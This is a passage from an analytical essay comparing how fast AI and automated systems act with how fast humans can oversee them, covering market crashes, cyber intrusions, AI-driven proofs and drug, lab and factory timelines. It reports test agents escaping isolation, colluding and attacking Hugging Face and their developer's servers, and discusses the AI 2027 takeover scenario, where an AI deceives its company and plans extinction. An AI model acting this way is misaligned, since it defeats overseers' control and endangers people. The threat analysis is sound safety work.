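The fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of whatever volume the market had traded in the previous minute, at any price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. But they hold very little for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the market's short-term middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they soon began passing the contracts to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the last half-second before the pause, the price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, and it fell the last six of those points in five milliseconds.

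The program's selling can't fully explain the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that the program kept selling in a rising market until 2:51. It sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, faster than it had sold the first 35,000, but the price rose because buyers had returned.

Human hesitation made the second half of the crash worse. Trading firms told the SEC they had pulled out because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 percent at one point and 36 percent a minute later. Berman finds it remarkable that nobody in the market came up with $25 million to buy them when they were down 23 percent, since they rose by more than 25 percent in the next five minutes. The SEC then needed three months to assemble that day's records of share orders.

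### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician failed to install new software on one of eight servers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still had an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that turned on the new software also turned on the old program. The old program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the program when an order was complete, and had never tested it after that change.

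From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error, but they didn't generally read such messages. When trading began, the eighth server started sending orders and didn't stop. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second.

Senior staff saw the positions building up almost immediately but couldn't tell where they came from, because the account that held them also collected trades from other sources. While the system was still trading, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

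People at Knight could have prevented this without superhuman reactions. They had an hour and a half of warnings, then 45 minutes in which somebody could have disconnected the system, but they had no instructions on when to do that and tried to find the fault first. The account had a $2 million limit, which the positions would have passed in about a second at the morning's average rate, but the limit wasn't connected to an automatic stop.

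### Price jumps within a second

Other price movements are over before anyone could read a warning. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for jumps in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, or roughly a dozen per trading day across the market. The journal *Scientific Reports* published a version of the study in 2013.

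Johnson and colleagues compared the jumps with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and act on it. The sizes of jumps that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size always divides the frequency by the same factor. The pattern broke down when the researchers included jumps shorter than about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. They concluded that below these durations machines set prices without people.

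Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader looks at the last m price movements and picks one of 2^(m+1) strategies. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so m is small. If m is 3, a thousand programs would have to share only 16 strategies, about 60 to each, and those 60 would buy or sell at the same moment. Doubling the number of traders in a crowded market like this doubles the size of the price swings, whereas in a varied market it increases them by only about 40 percent.

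Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) offer a less exotic explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They studied 5,140 price jumps from four volatile months and traced 68 percent to one type of order. It lets a trader run through all the offers at one exchange, even when other exchanges have better prices further down their lists, because US rules protected only the best price at each exchange. One victim was BATS, a stock exchange whose own shares fell from $15.25 to $0.0002 in 1.5 seconds when they first went on sale in March 2012.

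Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, attribute at least 60 percent of the jumps they studied mainly to large orders to trade at once at any available price, which a person can place. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, likewise argue that the jumps depend on how few orders are waiting on the other side, whoever is trading. They counted 526 jumps in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase isn't good evidence of a trend, since 444 of the 2021 jumps happened in American Airlines shares on a single day, when investors who had bet against the company rushed to buy shares back.

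These objections are convincing about causes, and Johnson and colleagues admit that they had no data on who was trading. But it makes little difference to a human supervisor whether a crowd of programs or one careless order started the fall, because it ends before a person can react. The harm is usually small. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of the jumps had almost reversed after one further trade, though fewer than 40 percent reversed completely within a hundred trades.

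### Stopping a market automatically

Nobody can intervene within a second, so exchanges decide in advance when to stop trading. The rule behind the pause on 6 May applied when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price of the E-mini more than six points outside its normal range. For five seconds the exchange's computer stopped matching buyers with sellers, but traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price.

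The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to read a screen, but it was a thousand times longer than the last six points had taken to fall. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, later urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets. The share exchanges had no common rule for pauses that day, and individual firms and exchanges paused at different times under their own rules. The SEC soon approved a common rule that stopped trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Price bands, which block any trade outside a moving range, have since replaced it.

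Sandberg warns that circuit breakers like these stop only the events somebody described beforehand, and that they may create a false sense of security. A good trigger has to go off in every dangerous case without going off in harmless ones. It also has to measure the right thing, and a rule based on prices or volumes can miss danger that hasn't affected them yet.

One of Knight's controls blocked orders priced more than 9.5 percent away from the market, but it didn't cover orders that had arrived before the opening, as all 212 had. The year before, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when test data got into live trading. It prevented that mistake from recurring but didn't look for others. A market-wide rule triggered by a 10 percent rise in five minutes might not have helped either, because a share can rise that much over 45 minutes without triggering it.

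Markets are also unusually easy to stop. A five-second pause in trading injures nobody, and exchanges can cancel trades afterwards, as they did with the most extreme trades of 6 May. Automatic shutdown is harder to justify for a hospital's computers, because it could harm patients.

### Intruders and defenders

A stock exchange can halt trading while people work out what is happening, but a company can't pause everything when someone breaks into its network. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) measures how quickly criminals move from the first computer they enter to another in the same network. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike reports a 65 percent increase in speed since 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes one case in which the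 intruders began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

Defenders often take much longer to notice. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* reports that intruders went undiscovered for a median of 14 days in the break-ins the firm investigated in 2025, about 700 times as long as CrowdStrike's 29 minutes. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two firms count different cases and both sell protection against the threats they describe.

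The 14 days were up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes most of the increase to spies and to North Korean workers hired under false identities. The median for these groups was 122 days. They gain more from staying hidden than from acting quickly, like the slow program in Vinge's *True Names*. Other groups do act quickly, and some hand access to a partner in under 30 seconds. A defender who treats the first alert as minor and leaves it for a few hours may then find a serious break-in.

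AI agents can act in large numbers as well as quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers.

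People would struggle to supervise that many agents by reading what they write. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, or perhaps 20 words, without a break, 1,200 agents would produce 24,000 words a second. A person reads about four words a second, so keeping up would take 6,000 readers. Agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to run, so the real number would be lower, but still far more people than any company assigns to a test. Another AI could do the reading, but its operators would have to trust it to recognise an attack that nobody had described to it.

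### Two proofs in five weeks of work

A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check one if somebody writes out every step in a formal language. The checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before it. People have written out proofs this way for decades, but very slowly, because published proofs leave out most of the steps.

Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years before he announced a proof in 1993, then needed another year, and help from Richard Taylor, to repair a gap.

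Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, published a month earlier, is about the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of every finite kind of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days, or more than 600 pages a day. A team led by Georges Gonthier had taken six years, finishing in 2012, to formalize a 255-page part of the proof. At that pace, the whole classification would have taken about 350 years.

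The ratio between 350 years and 24 days is about 5,000, but much of it has nothing to do with faster thinking. Gonthier's team had to write out a lot of basic algebra before it could begin, and later projects could start from better libraries and tools. Mathematicians had already broken both proofs into very many smaller results, so dozens of agents could work on different ones at once. The checking program also returns its answer quickly, whereas a biologist may wait weeks to learn that an experiment has failed.

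In both cases, finding the proof took longest. People had spent years or decades on it before the agents started translating. AI systems now find new proofs too, but the 11 and 24 days don't measure how long that takes.

The projects also needed people to direct them. One researcher was in charge of the Fermat proof for 11 days, so it took at most 11 days of a person's attention, which is very little for a result of this kind. We can't tell from the project's length how often the agents would have gone wrong without that attention.

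A checking program can't confirm that the theorem it has checked is the one mathematicians meant. Somebody has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, whose statement fits on one line. It is harder for the classification, which lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, the largest with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. A mistake in one definition could mean that a valid proof proves the wrong statement. Reading the statement and definitions is still far less work than checking 15,000 pages by hand. Axiom's agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

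Understanding the proof takes even longer. A mathematician who read ten pages of the human proof every day would need more than four years to finish it. But other mathematicians or AI systems can use a checked theorem the day it appears, even if nobody yet understands why it is true.

### Who has to wait

The gap between thinking and acting depends on the task. A language model that takes seconds to send a robot one command can also have a proof checked entirely on a computer. In digital work, the people responsible for the machine are usually the ones who can't keep up.

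Sandberg describes this as a gap in speed between computation and control. A helmsman who reacts too late turns the boat too far one way and then too far the other. The problem goes away if the controller speeds up as much as the thing it controls, which is a good reason to use automatic safeguards. But people still have to set the safeguards' goals, and Sandberg notes that they need as much time as before to understand a new situation and deliberate about it.

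He applies this to the possibility that AI systems begin to improve themselves. If the change took years, governments would have time to think through their response. If it were somewhat faster, they would have to rely mostly on plans made in advance. Knight's technicians were in this position but had no plan. If the change were faster still, no human decision would come in time.

We can't tell from these cases how quickly a fast AI could cause physical harm. The flash crash and Knight's trades cost people money, and the intrusions gave attackers access to computers and data. Nobody had to build a weapon, grow a virus or move an army, so the cases don't show how long those things take. They also involved systems that people had already connected and built to obey electronic commands.

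Some physical systems meet that description too. Sandberg's example is nuclear missiles, which take about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington and about five between Islamabad and Delhi. They took years to build, but once they are ready to launch, that delay no longer gives anyone time to think. An attacker who shut down an essential service, such as electricity, wouldn't need to build anything either.

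## Where the action is physical: laboratories, medicine and factories

Somebody has to mix, grow or assemble new medicines, robots and power stations, since these can't be sent over a network. We can use the dates of recent projects to work out which stages AI has shortened. The dates are most detailed for drug development, because companies announce each trial as it starts.

### Eleven years for one drug

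The best-documented case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs and kills half of untreated patients within two or three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project began. One AI program combined data from patients' tissue with scientific papers, grant applications and trial records, then ranked the proteins that a drug might block. The top-ranked protein was TNIK, which is involved in several scarring processes but had not been studied as a target for this disease. Another program designed molecules to fit into a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones.

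The dates up to 2024 come mainly from Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) and *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. The dates from 2028 onwards are the company's plan, as reported in Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and the compound | Aug 2019 – Feb 2021 | 18 |
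| Laboratory and animal tests before human trials | Feb 2021 – Nov 2021 | 9 |
| Tiny test dose, then Phase 1, in healthy volunteers | Nov 2021 – Jan 2023 | 14 |
| Preparation for Phase 2a | Jan 2023 – Apr 2023 | 3 |
| Phase 2a, in 71 patients | Apr 2023 – Aug 2024 | 16 |
| Interval before Phase 3 | Aug 2024 – Sept 2026 | 25 |
| Recruitment of 320 patients for Phase 3 | Sept 2026 – Nov 2028 | 26 |
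| Treatment of the last patients, then results | Nov 2028 – Dec 2029 | 13 |
| Application and review | Dec 2029 – Sept 2030 | 9 |

The first Phase 3 patient took the drug on 9 September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The company plans for approval about four years later. Its accounts of the first stage differ by a few months, with the choice of compound dated to December 2020 in one and February 2021 in another. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, dates the discovery of the target to the end of 2019.

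The project would take 133 months, or about eleven years, from start to planned approval. If the first stage had taken no time at all, 115 months would remain. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast design would make the whole project only 1.16 times faster. Even that figure is too high, because the first 18 months included physical work as well as thinking. The early compounds blocked TNIK well but hardly dissolved in water, and liver extracts broke them down too quickly, so the chemists made and tested improved versions. The best of these were then tested in mice.

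AI has already saved much of the time it could. Insilico estimates that a conventional project takes three to six years to get this far. If rentosertib had needed four and a half years and everything else had stayed the same, the total would have been 169 months, so AI cut it by about a fifth. But Insilico's estimate may be too high. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, gives three to five years as the industry standard. *AI Meets IPF* gives two and a half to four years, and at the low end of that range AI saved only a year.

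Zhavoronkov told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Rentosertib's schedule allows 8.6 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval, about as long as other drugs take. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of 10.5 years for drugs in the decade to 2020, including 1.3 years of regulatory review, and a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a median of 7.9 years for nine biological drugs. The US regulator has classed rentosertib as a drug for a rare disease. According to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, such drugs typically take 7.2 years from their first trial to an application for approval, about a year less than rentosertib's schedule.

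### Biology, patients and paperwork

Surprisingly little of that time is spent waiting for biological processes. The Phase 2a trial treated each patient for 12 weeks but lasted 16 months because patients joined gradually. An American version of the trial was still recruiting its 60 patients in late 2024, according to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*, and wasn't due to finish until February 2026.

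Phase 3 will have the same problem. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals and 26 months to find 320 patients, so each hospital would enrol about one patient every four months. The disease is rare, with about seven new cases a year for every 100,000 Americans. Tripling the number of hospitals would take money and willing doctors more than intelligence, and at the same rate per hospital it would end recruitment about 17 months sooner, saving nearly as much time as instant design would have.

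The 25 months between the end of Phase 2a and the first Phase 3 patient are harder to explain. During that time, Insilico analysed and published its results, consulted regulators and prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company saved some time by going directly to Phase 3 in China without the usual Phase 2b. That saving came from a decision about trials, not from how fast AI designed the molecule. Much of the remaining work in such an interval is analysis, writing and answering questions, which language models do quickly, but the time also depends on investors and officials, who may not act as quickly.

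Better organisation could roughly double the speed of Insilico's project, while instant design alone would make it only 16 percent faster. These figures come from a rough calculation. If Insilico had still spent 18 months on design but had recruited all the patients for each trial within a month, left no gaps between stages and written its application immediately, the project would take about 65 months instead of 133. With instant design as well, it would take 47 months.

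The year of treatment in Phase 3 is much harder to shorten. In Phase 2a, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, and a gain of about 80 is enough to matter to a patient. With so few people, one or two unusual cases can shift the average considerably. More patients would fix that, but a 12-week trial of any size can't show whether the drug still works after a year, or whether it causes harm that takes months to appear. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the researchers called for longer trials.

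The steps of a Phase 1 trial also have to happen in order, because doctors can't safely start everyone on the highest dose. Insilico planned to give single doses to five groups of volunteers, with each group getting a higher dose than the last, and repeated doses to another five groups.

COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that people can remove many of the other delays. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found a median development time of 7.3 years for medicines registered in Europe over a ten-year period, but only eight months for the two fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Companies recruited tens of thousands of volunteers within months, and regulators examined results as they arrived. Faster thinking contributed little to this speed. Moderna, which made another of the vaccines, settled on its design two days after Chinese scientists published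 the virus's genome, so an instant design would have saved two days.

The comparison has limits, because the vaccine trials counted infections, which were common enough in 2020 to produce results in a few months, while lungs scar much more slowly. Governments also accepted enormous costs to end a pandemic and are unlikely to do the same for each new lung drug, though they could choose to. An AI that didn't care about the rules could also skip some of these stages.

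Better choices at the start may matter more than faster ones. Ren and colleagues note that a badly chosen target often fails only in Phase 2, years after the mistake. If AI doubled the share of drugs that succeed, each trial would take as long as before, but companies would need only half as many trials for every drug that reaches patients. Rentosertib is not yet much evidence either way, since it is one drug and hasn't finished Phase 3.

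The result also depends on where the timeline starts. *Timelines of translational science*, a 2017 study, measured from the start of research on the technology behind each drug. The median time to the first approval was 36 years, and clinical trials typically took only the last eight. If AI could shorten the earlier decades of basic research, the gain would be far larger than anything in rentosertib's timeline. But those decades also included many experiments, and we don't know how many a better thinker could have avoided.

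### An enzyme with no known function

Some of that early research consists of searching existing data. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a result from the company's new biology laboratory. The laboratory's scientists had asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, without human help. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

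Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs find only what they are told to look for. Experts therefore have to check the results for oddities, while the databases double in size every four years. In this search, an AI agent did the checking. While reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme gene, it noted a repeating pattern that it could see "by eye". The DNA belonged to viruses that infect bacteria, and the pattern resembled the repeats in CRISPR.

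Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory tests that the virus turns the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA. They hadn't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it does anything with those pieces, and its function was still unknown in early October. Credit for the finding is also disputed. A researcher at the University of Copenhagen says the finding matches unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

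Biologists took two years to confirm their guess about what CRISPR does. Finding out what the new enzyme does may take less time. Bacteria grow overnight, and in published data from one virus, RNA from the repeats was plentiful 15 minutes after infection. Each experiment should therefore be fairly quick compared with studies of lung disease. Much of the time will probably be spent deciding what to test, which AI can help with, and making altered viruses for the tests.

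### Robots at the laboratory bench

If experiments are short, a laboratory can save a lot of time by removing the pauses between them. A laboratory staffed for 40 hours a week is empty for the other 128, so running it day and night gives it more than four times as many hours in which to start experiments.

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, was an early attempt to use those hours. Robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays, and software chose the next recipe. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 41 of its 58 target compounds, all of them new.

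Other chemists soon reviewed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different atoms are mixed at random. The predictions had assumed that the atoms would be arranged in order, and the software misidentified the disordered compounds as the ordered ones.

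The robots in A-Lab seem to have worked well enough, but the interpretation of the X-ray patterns was weak, so faster furnaces would only have produced wrong answers sooner. A better model might read the patterns more reliably, but the laboratory may also need clearer ones, which take longer to record because the detector has to collect more X-rays. Heating adds another fixed delay because a powder has to stay hot until its atoms have rearranged themselves, which can take hours, although more furnaces would let the laboratory heat more powders at once.

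In a larger project, reported in February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory, had GPT-5 design recipes for making a protein outside living cells, using the working parts of broken-up bacteria. Ginkgo's robots mixed the recipes and measured the results, which GPT-5 used to plan the next round. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40 percent, from about $700 to $420 a gram. Once GPT-5 had access to the web and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and about two months to beat the best published cost.

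Three rounds in two months is about one every three weeks, although a reaction of this kind finishes within a day. Most of each round must have been spent on other things, such as preparing ingredients, waiting for machines and correcting mistakes. Better automation could reduce those delays a good deal. A model that ran ten times faster would probably have made little difference, because it was already planning thousands of reactions at a time.

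It also helped that the project used no living cells, so nobody had to wait for a culture to grow before measuring each recipe. If it had needed human cells that double once a day, growing one altered cell into a million would have taken 20 days, with or without robots. The work covered only one protein and one way of making it, so the saving may not carry over to others.

Newer results from protein design show a similar pattern. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had designed small proteins to stick to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in the field today. Protein engineers used to spend months designing a protein from scratch for each target. Two outside firms made and tested Claude's proteins, a step that still takes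 weeks.

A higher success rate reduces the number of tests needed more than the time they take. If 12 percent of designs work, a laboratory has to test 24 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does. If 30 percent work, it has to test only nine. But it can test 24 designs at once as easily as nine, so either batch takes the same few weeks. The higher success rate shortens the project only if the lower one would have required a second batch.

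Analysing the results has become very quick. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude analysed a contract laboratory's raw files in 23 minutes in one case and 19 in another, and that its results closely matched the laboratory's own. Anthropic observes that most recent AI discoveries have been in fields such as mathematics, where checking an answer is relatively fast.

### Robots in car factories

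A factory robot repeats the same movements thousands of times, so it has to be reliable for hours at a time. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with a 96 percent success rate.

That is impressive for a general-purpose machine, but it means one failure in every 25 attempts. If the robot handled one part a minute, a person would have to step in 19 times in an eight-hour shift. One worker might look after several such robots, which would save labour, but the factory couldn't run unattended at night. Raising the success rate to 99.9 percent would reduce the interruptions to about one every two shifts. Engineers can only confirm such a rate by testing the robot thousands of times.

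The robotics company Figure reported in late 2025 that its humanoids had spent eleven months in a longer trial at BMW's factory in South Carolina, placing metal parts for welding. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, or roughly one every 50 seconds. A person does the same job at about that pace, and a faster robot would be of little use unless the welding machines sped up too.

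Humanoid robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these are arms fixed to the floor that repeat a programmed movement. Better software could make some of them more versatile without anyone building a new machine, which may be the quickest way for AI to get more done in factories.

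### Data centres, power and chips

AI companies need buildings as well as robots, and they have more reason than almost anyone to build quickly, but their construction times still vary enormously.

| Project | Time taken |
|---|---|
| xAI's first data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 AI chips | 4 months |
| A large power transformer ordered in 2025, until delivery | 2½ years |
| TSMC's first chip plant in Japan, from start of construction to mass production | 2 years 8 months |
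| TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona, likewise | about 3½ years |
| A typical US power plant completed in 2023, from its application to join the grid | nearly 5 years |

The transformer figure comes from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and the one for power plants from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that the same process took less than two years in 2008. The wait grew over the next fifteen years because far more projects were applying to join the grid, and each had to wait for engineers to study its effects and for somebody to agree to pay for new lines. AI could shorten the first of these delays by speeding up the studies, so construction could go faster without any change to the physical work.

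xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided several of the usual delays in 2024. It moved into an empty factory instead of building one, and brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first. It then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. This is good evidence that a determined builder can get round a slow step, but it worked partly because the factory and the turbines already existed. Since then so many companies have ordered turbines that manufacturers have sold most of their output for years ahead.

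Chip plants are harder to build quickly. Builders have to keep the air almost free of dust and install hundreds of complicated machines, many of which only one or two companies make. TSMC built plants in both Japan and Arizona, and the difference in how long they took suggests that part of the delay is avoidable. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said in 2025 that the work in Arizona had taken at least twice as long as it would have in Taiwan, and blamed permits and a shortage of skilled workers.

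These times are a problem for the forecast that an automated economy could double about once a year. Binder's calculation assumed an average delay of six months for buildings, about half their construction time. On that basis, the delay for TSMC's two plants was between 16 and 21 months. Robots working around the clock might reduce this a lot, but nobody has yet built a chip plant that way.

Once a plant is running, a wafer of advanced chips still spends about three months in it, going through more than a thousand steps in a fixed order. The plant works on many thousands of wafers at once, so its throughput is high, but engineers who change the design have to wait three months to find out whether the change worked. An AI can shorten the wait for a good chip by catching mistakes before production starts, but each mistake it misses adds another three months.

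## What slow action prevents in catastrophe scenarios

An AI that wanted to harm people or take control from them would be limited by the same slow factories and laboratories as one that wanted to cure a lung disease. This slowness protects people only if they have enough time, between the first noticeable step of the AI's plan and the point when they can no longer stop it, to notice, work out what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out. A ten-year plan can still succeed if its first noticeable step comes late enough.

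### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether an AI could kill every human. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, with disease or by changing the climate, and ignored whether it would want to.

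Even if all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads were used, some people would probably survive, because people live in too many places and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The limit here is the number of warheads, not slow action, since the missiles already exist and take minutes to arrive.

Disease was a more plausible threat, and the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But even if it killed 99.99 percent of people, more than 800,000 would be left alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Many survivors would be in communities that had cut themselves off. The AI would have to find and kill them after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed.

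By RAND's estimate, a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases could warm the whole planet enough to make it uninhabitable. These gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, which wouldn't be enough. People make more plastic than that each year by weight, so industry could produce the gases, but secret workshops couldn't. A real case suggests how easily they would be detected. From about 2012, factories in eastern China broke an international ban by making a gas that damages the ozone layer. Emissions rose by only about 13,000 tonnes a year, less than a ten-thousandth of RAND's figure, and monitoring stations still picked up the increase. But scientists didn't publish the finding until 2018, and they needed another year to trace the source.

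Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people. Slow action matters most for the fourth. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's judgment that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Data centres typically keep enough fuel for a few days of backup power. After that, somebody has to run the power stations, repair the lines and replace broken parts.

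An AI that killed the people who maintain it before it had machines to do their work would therefore soon stop running. To get those machines, it would need mines, factories and a great many robots, which take years to build and are hard to hide. This is the best argument that slow physical action protects people. It doesn't cover an AI that didn't care whether it survived, although such an AI would probably leave some people alive. Vermeer himself thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

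### Control can come before extinction

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that the RAND study set too high a threshold. An attacker who wants control doesn't have to kill everyone, only to break people's ability or will to resist. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 8,000 people in the country.

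The comparison is less favourable to the AI than the reply suggests. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and had spent years building the bombers. The threat worked because the Dutch could see that Germany was able to carry it out. An AI would need to build an army, take one over, or convince people that it had one.

The reply is right, though, that losing control and going extinct are separate events, and that their order matters. An AI in control could make people run the power stations while it built their replacements. Nobody could interrupt it, so it could take as long as it liked over every slow step in RAND's scenarios. A commenter defending the reply's argument says such an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. The slow steps protect people only if the AI has to complete them before it takes control.

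### Two and a half years in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the loss of control comes first. In its darker ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds an AI, Agent-4, that secretly works against it. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | What people could still do |
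|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them | Stop using it |
| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to go on using it | Reverse the decision |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials and could attempt a coup | "Pull the plug", probably for the last time |
| End of 2028 | Automated zones make a million robots a month | Object, against the advice of an AI they trust |
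| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs give way to a joint successor under a sham peace deal | Very little |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Nothing |

By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 has done a century of thinking in six months, a speed-up of about 200 times. At that rate, the two and a half years between its chance of a coup and the final attack would amount to 500 years of thinking at human speed. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's creators, includes this wait as a topic, "Why so long until AI takeover?" In the scenario, slow action does postpone the attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains the date of 2030 by saying that the AI must first automate enough of the economy to survive without people.

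The delay saves nobody in the story, because people can see the build-up and want it to continue. Investors put trillions of dollars into the factories. Each country's AI tells its military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so the robots look like protection.

According to the scenario, this would work even if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That seems doubtful, because officials, engineers, rival companies and two suspicious governments would all have to keep misreading the evidence for more than two years. By then a newspaper has already published the researchers' warning, and a fifth of Americans consider AI the country's most important problem. A long build-up gives an AI more time to persuade people, but it also gives them more chances to catch it lying.

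The scenario's date for making a million robots a month also looks too early. That is about 22 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2024. An economy that doubles once a year couldn't reach that rate in months, so the scenario has existing factories switch to making robots, as car makers switched to weapons in the Second World War. Even in that emergency, Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that robots can't be copied like software, and they include the supply of components in their estimates. A car plant can assemble robots quickly only if suppliers already make enough motors and gears for the joints.

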